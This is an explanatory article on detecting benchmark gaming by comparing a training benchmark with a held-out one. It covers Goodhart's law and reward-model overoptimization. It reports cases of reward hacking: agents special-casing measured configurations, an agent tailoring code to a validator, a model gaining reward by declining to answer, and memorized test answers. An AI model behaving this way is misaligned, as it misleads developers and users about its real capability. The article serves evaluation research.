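# Using a second, held-out benchmark to detect benchmark gaming

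## What the test is and what it is meant to catch

Developers of AI systems measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a coding model on benchmark A, and its score there rises from 50% to 80%. On benchmark B, another set of programming tasks that the developer kept out of training, the model's score falls from 50% to 40%. If the model had simply become better at programming, its score on B should have risen too, so at least some of the 30-point gain on A probably came from something else. Developers can test for this by keeping a second benchmark out of development and checking whether its score moves with the first.

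The developer cares about the capability, which is what the system can do in real use. A benchmark is meant to measure that capability but never does so perfectly. The training benchmark, A, produces the score that guides development. The held-out benchmark, B, is meant to measure the same capability, but its items and scores do not influence development. Some developers already work this way. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes a large suite of tasks for making development decisions and four other benchmarks that the team held back, each matching one broad capability it was trying to improve.

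Benchmark gaming means raising a benchmark score without a matching rise in the capability the benchmark is meant to measure, whether or not anyone intended it. Definitions differ on whether intent matters. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) reserves the term for strategic actions that raise a model's leaderboard rank. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) focuses instead on the cause of the gain, and uses "benchmark optimization", or "benchmaxxing", when a model gains by relying on quirks of the benchmark without improving at the task in general. The broader sense suits a test that consists of two scores, because intent can't be inferred from scores.

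Benchmark gaming is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once someone optimizes it. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The popular wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits this wording to Strathern, and Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* credits it to Hoskin. A benchmark score is informative as long as it correlates with the capability it is meant to measure, and optimizing the score weakens that correlation.

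### How a benchmark steers development

The most direct route is gradient training. The developer trains the model on A's tasks, or on tasks made to resemble them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to raise the score. This can happen by accident, because public benchmarks end up on the web pages that developers collect as training data. The presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in that data is called contamination.

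A benchmark can also influence a model that never trained on it. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at different points in training. If a developer scores twenty checkpoints on A and releases the best, the choice favours a high score on A, whether it came from ability or luck. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) compares this to p-hacking, or trying analyses until one gives a publishable result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it adaptive overfitting, since information about the benchmark leaks into the developer's decisions. Choosing training data works the same way. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers selected training text to match a standard set of benchmarks. Their model came first on that set and third on tasks outside it.

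Gaming can also occur in search, where the weights stay fixed and the product under development is a program. An AI agent proposes code, a harness scores it, and the agent tries to improve on the best version so far. (The harness is the software around a model during a test: prompts, tools, limits and scoring code.) Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, ran such a loop with three leading language models on programs for graphics processors. The loop kept a new program only if it ran faster on the measured configurations, and Gallego scored the final program once on a held-out configuration that the loop had never measured. No one had told the models to game the benchmark, but of 53 programs that had gained at least 5%, 16 failed to carry the gain over. One of them contained a special fast path for the exact case the benchmark measured. Compared with the starting program, it ran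 about eight times as fast on that case and 10% slower on the held-out one. Two of the 16 failures were not signs of gaming, since the hardware was already near its limit on the held-out configuration and left no room for a speedup.

A search can even produce plain text. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) studied agents that revise their own written instructions after practising on training tasks. A common fault was to write down a fix for one task as a rule for every task. One such edit raised the training score by 5 points but lowered the test score by 5.

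### The procedure

The test itself is short to state.

1. Score the starting model on both benchmarks before training begins. Fix the harness for each benchmark at this point, because a new prompt or a longer time limit can move a score without any change in the model.
2. Train or select on A only. Neither B's tasks nor B's scores should reach anyone who makes development decisions.
3. Score both benchmarks again at checkpoints chosen in advance.
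4. Compare the change on B with the change that A's gain would lead one to expect.
5. If there is a gap, find out what caused it: read the model's answers, inspect the grading and search the training data.

The comparison in step 4 gives the divergence:

divergence = (observed change on B) − (expected change on B)

If B rose by two points for every three on A in earlier, trusted training runs, a gain of 30 points on A predicts a gain of 20 on B. In the hypothetical case, B fell by 10 instead, so the divergence, the actual change minus the predicted one, is −30 points. Transfer, the part of the gain on A that also appears on B, is zero.

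The expected change on the held-out benchmark seldom equals the gain on A. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found larger gains on the benchmarks that had guided its choice of data than on the held-out ones, and attributed part of the difference to the held-out ones being harder.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant, applies the whole procedure. It pairs one development benchmark with one unseen benchmark for each of five skills and reports scores on both after successive stages of training. In mathematics, the smaller model went from 31.5 to 43.7 on the development benchmark, MATH, and from 32.3 to 35.4 on the unseen one, DeepMind Mathematics. In another experiment, leaving the mathematics data out of the first stage lowered the score by 8 points on MATH and 9 on DeepMind Mathematics,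 so that data had helped on both about equally. At the same rate, the later gain of 12.2 points on MATH should have come with a gain of at least 12 on DeepMind Mathematics, but the gain there was only 3.1.

The developers concluded that they had overfitted to MATH to some extent, and they offer a hypothesis about why. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting notation, and the model also wrote LaTeX on DeepMind Mathematics, which did not require it. This often disrupted the model's reasoning and made the software that extracts the final answer fail. If the hypothesis is right, some of the missing points reflect answers that the grader could not read, and the model's mathematics improved by more than the 3.1-point gain suggests.

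### Why an item split does not replace a second benchmark

Most benchmarks already have a safeguard called an item split, which divides the benchmark's questions into a training part and a test part. This works well against memorization, because a model that has stored the answers to the training questions gains nothing on questions it has not seen. But both parts have the same authors, format and grader. If a program can fool a coding benchmark's grader by printing a success message and exiting, the trick works on every question in either part.

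A model can also learn how a benchmark's questions are made. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) points out that practice on examples from a benchmark teaches a model the statistical regularities of its tasks, which can raise the score without improving general reasoning. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026), Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues measured this effect on MathNet-Retrieve, where a search model must find a restatement of a given mathematics problem. A language model had written the restatements, all under one published prompt. Habibullah and colleagues ran nearly the same prompt through a different company's model to produce 6,145 training examples. Before training on them, a small search model ranked the right document first for 8.3% of queries on the benchmark's easy tier; afterward, it did so for 62.4%. A second copy of the model, trained on equally many examples from algebra software,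 reached only 17.1%.

That 45-point lead shrank to under 10 points on real duplicates, which are problems that human authors had printed in two languages. Leaked questions accounted for about one of the 45 points, so a search for contamination would have explained almost none of the lead. Splitting MathNet-Retrieve in two would not have helped either, because both halves came from the same prompt.

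Both trained models also scored lower on the real duplicates (66.3% and 56.5%) than the untrained model (84.7%). This drop is weaker evidence of gaming than the loss of the lead, because both models were trained only on English, which may have damaged their ability to match problems across languages.

Lambert distinguishes overfitting from over-optimization. Overfitting is memorizing training examples instead of learning a general pattern, and it appears as a performance gap between two parts of the same dataset. In over-optimization, the model gets better at its training objective, even on new examples, but that objective is the wrong target. Lambert illustrates over-optimization with an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). They used a large scoring model in place of human judgment, trained smaller scoring models to imitate it, and optimized a language model's answers against the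 smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score peaked and then fell.

An item split, which reserves some of a benchmark's questions for testing, detects overfitting but misses most over-optimization. A second benchmark can detect both but can't distinguish between them, so it is useful to keep the item split as well. If the coding model scores 80% on benchmark A's training questions and 52% on its reserved questions, it has mostly memorized the training questions. If it scores 80% and 79% while its score on benchmark B falls to 40%, it has learned something that works throughout A but doesn't carry over to B.

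### What the comparison can reveal

In principle, comparing a model's scores on benchmarks A and B can reveal any trick that raises its score on A but not on B. The comparison can't detect a shared exploit, because there is no gap between the scores when a shortcut raises both without improving the capability they are meant to measure.

Memorized answers are the plainest case of benchmark gaming. The crudest demonstration is *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), which trained small models on the test questions of nine benchmarks but not on those of a tenth benchmark.

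One model scored above 95% on the benchmarks it had seen and 8.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test it had not seen. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model had apparently not even learned to answer in the right form. Current systems show a smaller gap. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% of a set of familiar tasks and 68.0% after slight changes to their requirements or starting code. On one task, harmonizing a tune in the style of a Bach chorale, the model listed the four vocal ranges that a hidden test checks, although the instructions give none. This suggests prior exposure to the test but doesn't prove it, since vocal ranges are textbook knowledge.

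Format tricks exploit a benchmark's conventions. Lebryk and colleagues tested speech recognition systems on recordings whose official transcripts contain errors, and on recordings in which they had silenced a spoken number. The highest-scoring open models often reproduced the official transcript anyway, including its errors and the silenced numbers. This behavior often weakened on new speakers from the same kind of source, so fresh recordings can expose it.

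Grader exploits raise a score by taking advantage of how the scoring works. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term "reward hacking" for unintended solutions that earn a high reward in training. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for making software run faster, describes an agent that worked out how the validator tested its program and then rewrote the code to fit those conditions. This exploit would earn no credit on a held-out benchmark with a different validator.

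Narrow specialization is harder to judge, because the skill is real. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) describe a real case much like the invented one in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. OpenHands LM 32B is a coding model that its developers trained on records of agents resolving software issues. It scores 37.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of such issues, while the model it started from scores 7.0%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, the score fell from 28.2% to 25.8%. The drop is about eight problems out of 341 in a single run, so it is safer to conclude that the model didn't improve than that it got worse.

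Shibaev and colleagues also built repair tasks from Django, the project behind 46% of SWE-bench Verified, because repairing a large codebase and solving a short puzzle may be different skills. The score on Django tasks dropped from 47.4% to 13.9%. Some of that drop may come from answers in the wrong format, since this model sometimes failed to follow the instructions.

Whether such a result counts as gaming depends on the capability the developer claims. *PERFOPT-Bench* notes that tuning a program to one fixed workload can be sound engineering if that is the workload the program will run. Similarly, OpenHands LM may suit a company that only needs a model to resolve issues like those in SWE-bench, but the company would be wrong to read the 37.2% as a measure of general coding ability.

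## Why the two scores come apart

A simple model treats each benchmark score as a sum:

score on A = capability + A's specific part + noise

score on B = capability + B's specific part + noise

Capability appears in both lines, so changing it changes both scores. A's specific part covers whatever earns points on A alone, such as memorized answers, familiarity with A's format or a trick that exploits A's grader. This part can also be negative, for example when a model solves the problems but writes its answers in a form that the grader can't parse. Noise is the random variation that gives the same model a slightly different score on a second run.

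Suppose a coding model starts with 50 points of capability and zero in either benchmark's specific part, so it scores 50% on both. Training then raises its score on A to 80%. The score on A alone can't show where the 30 points came from, because any split between capability and A's specific part would produce the same score. The score on B can show how much came from capability if B's specific part has stayed the same, which is partly why developers keep B out of training. The table leaves out noise.

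| Pattern | Capability | A's specific part | Score on A | Score on B | Simplest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise equally | 50 → 80 | 0 → 0 | 50 → 80 | 50 → 80 | The whole gain is capability, or a shared exploit raised both scores |
| B rises less | 50 → 65 | 0 → 15 | 50 → 80 | 50 → 65 | Half the gain is specific to A |
| B stays flat | 50 → 50 | 0 → 30 | 50 → 80 | 50 → 50 | The whole gain is specific to A |
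| B falls | 50 → 40 | 0 → 40 | 50 → 80 | 50 → 40 | The model lost capability while it gained on A |
| B rises, then falls | 50 → 60 → 45 | 0 → 5 → 35 | 50 → 65 → 80 | 50 → 60 → 45 | Early training helped, and later training did harm |

When B falls to 40%, the part of A's score that is specific to A must grow by 40 points. This exceeds the total gain on A because it also has to offset the 10 points of lost capability.

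The arithmetic works only if a given improvement in capability raises both scores by the same amount. This is seldom true, so a developer should compare B's gain with the gain that earlier, trusted runs would predict. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) notes that a gap between two measures depends on their units, and warns against comparing unrelated benchmarks without calibrating them first. Wahi also suggests subtracting the gap that existed before optimization, so that training isn't blamed for a benchmark that gave inflated scores from the start.

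### How selection produces a gap without gaming

The score on B can rise less than the score on A through luck alone. Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 50% on both benchmarks, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. (A model with an even chance of answering each of 280 questions correctly has about that much noise.) The developer scores all 20 on A and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that checkpoint scores 55.6% on A but 50% on B, because its luck on A doesn't carry over.

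The gap widens slowly as the number of candidates grows, averaging 7.5 points with 100 checkpoints and 9.7 with 1,000. For large n, the best of n independent draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this standard result in its proofs. Checkpoints from a single training run resemble one another and their chance errors are partly shared, so the real effect should be smaller than these figures.

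In practice checkpoints also differ in capability. If capability varies among the 20 with a standard deviation of 3 points, as much as the noise does, the winner scores about 58% on A but has only about 54 points of capability, so it should score 54% on B. The real share of its lead is

Var(capability) / (Var(capability) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance, or the square of the standard deviation. Here the share is one half. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive this result for the case in which both quantities follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, a higher score on A always predicts a higher capability, though by less than the score suggests. Luck of this kind can shrink the gain on B but can't turn it into a loss.

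Running the winner on A again removes the luck from random variation in its answers, but not the part of its score that is specific to A, which selection favours just as much. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) points out that an optimizer with a large search budget and a fixed set of tasks can find candidates that score higher on those tasks while doing no better, or worse, on others. The study tested optimizers for AI agents in two phases on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. One optimizer, GEPA, made strong gains on the first set of tasks, but those gains transferred weakly or negatively once the study introduced the second set.

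### Why a fall needs a further cause

If the gains from optimization are all specific to A, the score on B doesn't change. Wahi gives an example from a production system that had to find defects and explain its findings. After the system's prompt was changed to copy the vocabulary that an AI judge rewarded, the share of explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The precision with which the system identified defects didn't change, and there is no sign that the new prompt did any damage.

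A flat score on B therefore shows only that the gain didn't transfer. For the score on B to fall, something must also reduce the capability or the part of the score specific to B.

If the errors in A's score are independent of capability, then whatever their distribution, selecting high-scoring checkpoints can't by itself leave the developer with less capability, on average, than choosing at random. A more capable checkpoint can reach a given score with a less favorable error, so it is at least as likely to reach that score as a less capable one.

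Large errors can still wipe out a gain. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a score as true utility plus an error and examines what happens as the required score rises without limit. If very large errors are rare enough (a light tail) and independent of utility, expected utility keeps growing. If they are more common (a heavy tail), nearly all the highest scores come from huge errors, and expected utility falls back to that of a random choice. The evidence pointed to light tails in the two reward models the paper examined (models that score answers in place of human raters).

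Selection may do more harm when the benchmark's grader can be exploited, because a checkpoint that happens to find a way to get full marks gains more points than any plausible improvement in capability would bring. Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so the mathematical limit applies only loosely, but B should rise while selection is mild and drift back toward 50% as selection gets stricter.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same kind of sum and distinguish a weak from a strong form of the law. In the weak form, further optimization of the measure doesn't improve the goal. In the strong form, it makes the goal worse, because higher scores among the top scorers go with lower values of the goal. Which form applies depends heavily on the tail of the error distribution. Suppose a measure correlates with the goal at 0.99. If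 the errors are normally distributed, the paper's approximation implies that the measure stays useful until selection keeps only about one candidate in 50 billion. If the errors have a long tail, keeping fewer than the top 14% can become counterproductive.

Capability falls below its starting level only if gains on A come at its expense. Kwa and colleagues cite work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which limited resources force this trade-off, because optimizing a score that leaves out some of what matters moves resources away from what it omits. The graphics program with the special fast path in Gallego's study may be an example.

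*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a more direct trade-off. A model training on legal reasoning could earn more reward by refusing to commit to an answer, but it then had no chance of answering correctly. Between steps 15 and 45 of a planned 476, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50.0% to 33.3%, with declines on all 16 tasks. The share of answers in the required format followed nearly the same pattern as accuracy, so some of the drop may reflect formatting failures rather than lost legal knowledge. Accuracy wasn't measured before step 15, so it's unclear whether it rose first.

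A fall on B doesn't prove a trade-off, however, because training can damage a capability for reasons unrelated to A, such as forgetting.

### The four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these mechanisms into four variants, and each leads to different expectations about B.

Regressional Goodhart is the selection effect described above, in which choosing candidates for a high score also chooses them for error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. As a result, B should rise less than A. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the effect to drafting basketball players on height alone, and suggests that it is the easiest variant to deal with, since Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. For the 20 checkpoints of varying capability, the correction is to halve the winner's lead.

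In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes a system outside the range in which the measure tracked the goal. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds its design limit. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers are better throughout a reward model's training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers without limit, and a language model optimized against it will eventually write answers that are far too long. In this variant, B should rise at first and then flatten or fall.

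The turning point is hard to predict, because the change can be sharp and lies beyond anything observed so far. In the position paper *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate it in advance. This is a good reason to score B at several checkpoints. If B rises from 50% to 60% during a run and then falls back to 50%, the first and last scores alone make it look as if nothing transferred. The middle checkpoint was better than either end, and the developer would probably want to keep it.

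Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the score by a route that bypasses the goal. For example, a teacher can raise grades by changing them in the register, without teaching the students anything. If the intervention affects only benchmark A, the score on the held-out benchmark B should stay flat. But Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a teacher who trains general test-taking skills before two tests whose scores normally correlate. That training can raise both scores even if the students know no more about the subject. The equivalent for AI benchmarks would be an exploit that works on both, and B would then rise along with A.

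Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. The standard example, which may not be true, is that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In AI evaluation, the second party could be a company that wants a high place on a leaderboard. It can use any of the other mechanisms, so this variant has no distinctive pattern of scores. A company that games A and knows nothing about B will probably leave its B score unchanged or lower it, but it can raise that score too if it guesses what B contains.

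### A controlled demonstration

With real benchmarks, nobody can fill in the capability column of the table. Gao and colleagues could fill it in because they replaced human judgment with a large scoring model and stipulated that its judgments were the truth. This model, which they called the gold model, was a reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They set aside a tenth of these labels for validation and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

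They optimized a language model's answers against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks its favourite, much as a developer picks the best of n checkpoints. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm changes the language model's weights step by step to earn higher proxy scores. To measure how far optimization had gone, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the answers of the optimized model and those of the original. With d for the square root of that divergence, the gold score R, counted from zero at the start, closely followed these curves:

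best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how fast the gain erodes, and both vary with the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, or choosing among about 150 answers per prompt. The gain disappears at d = 4, which would take about 24 million answers per prompt because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

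Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions on data up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller β, and proxies trained on more labels also did better. The size of the language model made less difference than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

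Gao and colleagues concluded that regressional Goodhart alone couldn't explain their results, because normally distributed noise can't make the gold score fall while the proxy score keeps rising. They attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, which they linked to β, and interpreted part of α as the regressional effect. They didn't expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warned that their curves might not hold for stronger models.

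Later work has found the same general shape elsewhere, but the exact formula is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that learn from preference data without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but the quadratic in d that Gao and colleagues had used only for best-of-n fitted about equally well.

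Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the proxy's training data from 600 comparisons to 300,000. The highest gold score that optimization could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A proxy trained on more comparisons can withstand more optimization, but each further improvement requires multiplying the data by a much larger factor.

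Another remedy is to retrain the proxy on fresh labels during optimization. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same distance d among k proxies adds βd log k to the final gold score without changing the regressional loss. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization, but with smaller gains each time.

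Optimizing against an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true score rise and then fall. Wahi summarizes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) that finds four possibilities: the true score can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. For example, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks the answers correctly, so optimizing against it does no harm.

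### The held-out benchmark is also a proxy

In these experiments, Gao and colleagues defined the gold score as true quality, so it had no specific part, and any fall in it was a fall in quality. The held-out benchmark B does have a specific part, so a fall on B may mean that the capability declined or that the model's answers stopped suiting B's grader, as probably happened with Tulu 3's LaTeX answers. A rise on B is ambiguous in the same way. The experiments show that optimizing a proxy can damage the goal, which is a good reason to keep a second benchmark, but they don't show how reliably a second benchmark would detect the damage.

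Even with a perfect match to the gold model, the labels would still differ from what people actually want. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out this difference, and they mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

Lambert describes an experiment at Anthropic that comes closer to the situation with two benchmarks. Researchers split a set of human preference data in half and trained a separate 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half. They optimized a language model against one preference model and scored it with both. Like B, the second preference model is imperfect and plays no part in the optimization. But both halves of the data came from the same pool of judgments. If the raters were too fond of long answers, both preference models would probably learn that preference, and a language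 model that padded its answers would score higher on both.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) shows how much can depend on the choice of second measure. The researchers trained language models to write stories, using small AI judges for feedback and a larger AI judge as the gold standard. In one run, the language model's gold rating, an Elo score calculated from wins and losses in pairwise comparisons, rose to 803 and then fell to 501. The gold judge had learned from votes on stories posted to Reddit. It agreed with 79% of the votes on stories it hadn't seen, but nobody checked its judgments of the generated stories against those of human readers.

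The gold judge usually gave higher ratings to writers trained by small judges that gave only a verdict than to writers trained by small judges that reasoned first. The verdict-only writers reached higher peaks in seven of eight matched comparisons. Raychev and colleagues then showed stories from two of those comparisons to a different AI judge, which preferred the verdict-only writers in 42 of 80 pairs, about what chance would give. Eighty pairs are too few to overturn the original ranking. The second judge also didn't retest the fall from 803 to 501, so the evidence for that fall still comes from a single imperfect judge.

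## Choosing a second benchmark for the same capability

B is an imperfect measure too, so a developer has to decide how closely it should resemble A. B can range from A's own questions in different words to a record of how well the system does its job in real use. A more distant B shares fewer of A's quirks but is more likely to measure a different capability.

| Second measure | How to get it | What it adds to the search | What it still shares with A |
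|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | Rewrite A's questions and keep the answers | Memorized wording | Answers, recipe, format, grader |
| New items from the same recipe | Repeat A's procedure with fresh material | Memorized questions and answers | Recipe, format, grader |
| A different benchmark for the same task | Choose or write one independently | Familiarity with A's recipe or format, exploits of A's grader | The general idea of the task, sometimes the format |
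| Performance in real use | Track the results of actual work | Whatever both benchmarks leave out | Very little |

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of inflated score, which correspond to the first three rows. It calls all three "contamination" because it defines the term by the effect on scores rather than by what the training data contains.

Syntax-specific inflation disappears when the wording changes, because the model has memorized the exact text. Dekoninck and colleagues consider this the worst kind, and they measured it by having GPT-4 Turbo rephrase each question. Sample-specific inflation survives rephrasing but not new questions. A model might correctly answer one word problem however it is phrased, yet fail on another of the same type. The researchers measured this with about 1,000 new questions per benchmark, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote because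 repeating the benchmark's original procedure, their preferred method, is often infeasible. Benchmark-specific inflation carries over to new questions of the same kind but not to another benchmark for the same task. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, they used MathQA as the other benchmark.

A B that is very different from A also detects the kinds of inflation that a more similar one would, so a gap on it doesn't show which kind is present. Using several second benchmarks, each less similar to A than the last, can separate them. Suppose the coding model from the earlier example starts at 50% on A and on three equally difficult alternatives. After training, it scores 80% on A, 76% on reworded items, 62% on new items made the same way as A's, and 55% on a different benchmark. Of the 30 points gained on A, 4 depended on exact wording, 14 on previous exposure to the questions,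 and 7 on the way A's items were made, their format or the grader. The remaining 5 carried over to the different benchmark.

Reworded questions on their own are a weak test, because a model that has memorized a question can often answer the reworded version too, which raises its score on the second benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately trained small models on benchmark questions. Among the GSM8K models that scored detectably higher on the original questions than on reworded ones, the estimated inflation was on average 2.28 times as large when measured against new questions as when measured against reworded ones. Models that had trained on rephrased questions, or had seen the questions only once, showed no detectable gap on reworded questions.

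A model with a real skill can seem to have an inflated score if the second benchmark gives it no chance to use that skill. Dekoninck and colleagues call benchmark-specific inflation by far the least severe kind, and they warn that it must be interpreted more carefully because even small differences between benchmarks can affect a model's performance. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 58.9% on GSM8K, about 36 points higher than its MathQA score would predict based on other models' results on the two benchmarks. The researchers suspect that much of this gap came from the format. GSM8K let the model write out its reasoning, which Phi-2's training had emphasized, while MathQA required it to pick an option immediately.

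The ranking by severity suits question-and-answer benchmarks better than coding benchmarks. A grader exploit also works on new questions made the same way, so it would count as benchmark-specific inflation even if the model had solved nothing.

The main drawback of a close B is that it shares A's loopholes, much as the two parts of an item split do. A distant B avoids this problem, but critics can object that it measures something else. A developer who can maintain two held-out benchmarks should therefore keep one close and one distant. If A and the close benchmark rise together while the distant one stays flat, memorized questions are an unlikely explanation, and the developer can focus on the recipe, the format, the grader and the possibility that the distant benchmark tests a different skill.

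Both benchmarks are meant to approximate performance in real use, which is slow to measure. For example, a company could count how many of a coding agent's changes its engineers still keep after a month. That number also depends on which tasks the engineers give the agent and how strictly they review the results, and both may change while the model is in training. The count is better suited to an occasional check than to scoring every checkpoint.

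### Whether both benchmarks measure the same capability

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two requirements for deciding whether tests measure the same trait. Different measures of the trait should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree with each other more than with measures of other traits (discriminant validity). Two questionnaires may agree partly because both are questionnaires, so Campbell and Fiske recommended measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations.

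The same design works for AI models. A researcher could test 30 models on coding and history, using a multiple-choice benchmark and a written-answer benchmark for each subject. If the two coding benchmarks correlate at 0.8 while the two multiple-choice benchmarks correlate at 0.5, the subject affects scores more than the format does, and both coding benchmarks probably measure coding. If the correlations are reversed, the format affects scores more.

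Most AI benchmarks correlate with one another, whatever their subject. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind an index that combines 39 benchmarks. This method finds the weighted sums of scores that account for as much of the variation among models as possible. The first sum captured about half the variance, and every benchmark in it had a positive weight. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had a weight of 0.30, and SWE-bench Verified had 0.23. Epoch AI filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look somewhat more alike than they are.

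The second component was borderline statistically significant, and the remaining components looked like noise. Models that scored high on the second component were good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and perhaps mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's model, Claude, which is why the paper's title includes the word "Claudiness".

A science quiz might therefore correlate well enough with a coding benchmark to pass as a second measure of coding. Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce such correlations. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. The Claudiness component is slight evidence for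 the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents apparently didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

If one ability drives scores on both benchmarks, a model that gains 30 points on benchmark A should also gain on the held-out benchmark B, and a flat score on B is suspicious. If the two benchmarks measure separate abilities, B may stay flat because nobody trained the model on the ability it measures. A high correlation between A and B scores across released models can't distinguish these cases, because the developers of those models had usually worked on both abilities.

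A more informative test is to improve a model honestly and see how both scores change. The developer makes a change that should raise the capability and isn't based on either benchmark, such as adding a large amount of ordinary, well-reviewed code to the training data. If A then rises by 6 points and B by 4, and similar changes produce similar proportions, B responds to the capability. The developer can also use this ratio to calculate the expected change on B when measuring the divergence. As a control, the developer can add history texts, which should barely change either coding score. These experiments apply Campbell and Fiske's two requirements to gains instead of levels.

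Tulu 3 did nearly the reverse of this when it left out the mathematics data, and both mathematics scores dropped by similar amounts.

The trusted change should be about as narrow as the training under suspicion. A bigger model tends to do better on everything, so switching to one doesn't show whether practice at repairing large programs helps with short puzzles. That evidence is missing for the coding model OpenHands LM, whose gain on SWE-bench Verified didn't carry over to LiveCodeBench. The lack of a gain is a warning sign if honest practice at repairs normally raises LiveCodeBench scores. Otherwise, LiveCodeBench was a poor choice of second benchmark for this model.

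### Retro-holdouts

When a benchmark's authors have published all its questions, someone has to write the held-out ones afterward. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) call the result a retro-holdout, a new dataset so similar to the published one that both could have come from the same source. If the match is good enough, the only important difference is that the original set has been public.

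The researchers made a second, held-out benchmark for part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common false answers. They recommend basing each new question on an original drawn at random, without replacement. They wrote the questions without language models so that no model's habits would affect the results. Then they looked for differences between the two sets and revised. For example, when a plot showed that the original questions were slightly more similar to one another than the new ones were, they went back to examine word frequencies.

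The finished set had to pass four tests.

1. Models that predate TruthfulQA should find both sets equally hard, because they can't have trained on either. The scores of three such models differed by between 1 and 3 points.
2. A small language model, trained to tell the two sets apart, should do no better than guessing. It was right 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
3. The new questions should resemble one another in meaning about as much as the originals do, according to a numerical measure of similarity between texts.
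4. People who see two original questions and one new one should be unable to pick out the new one. They succeeded 31.3% of the time, slightly less than the 33.3% expected from guessing.

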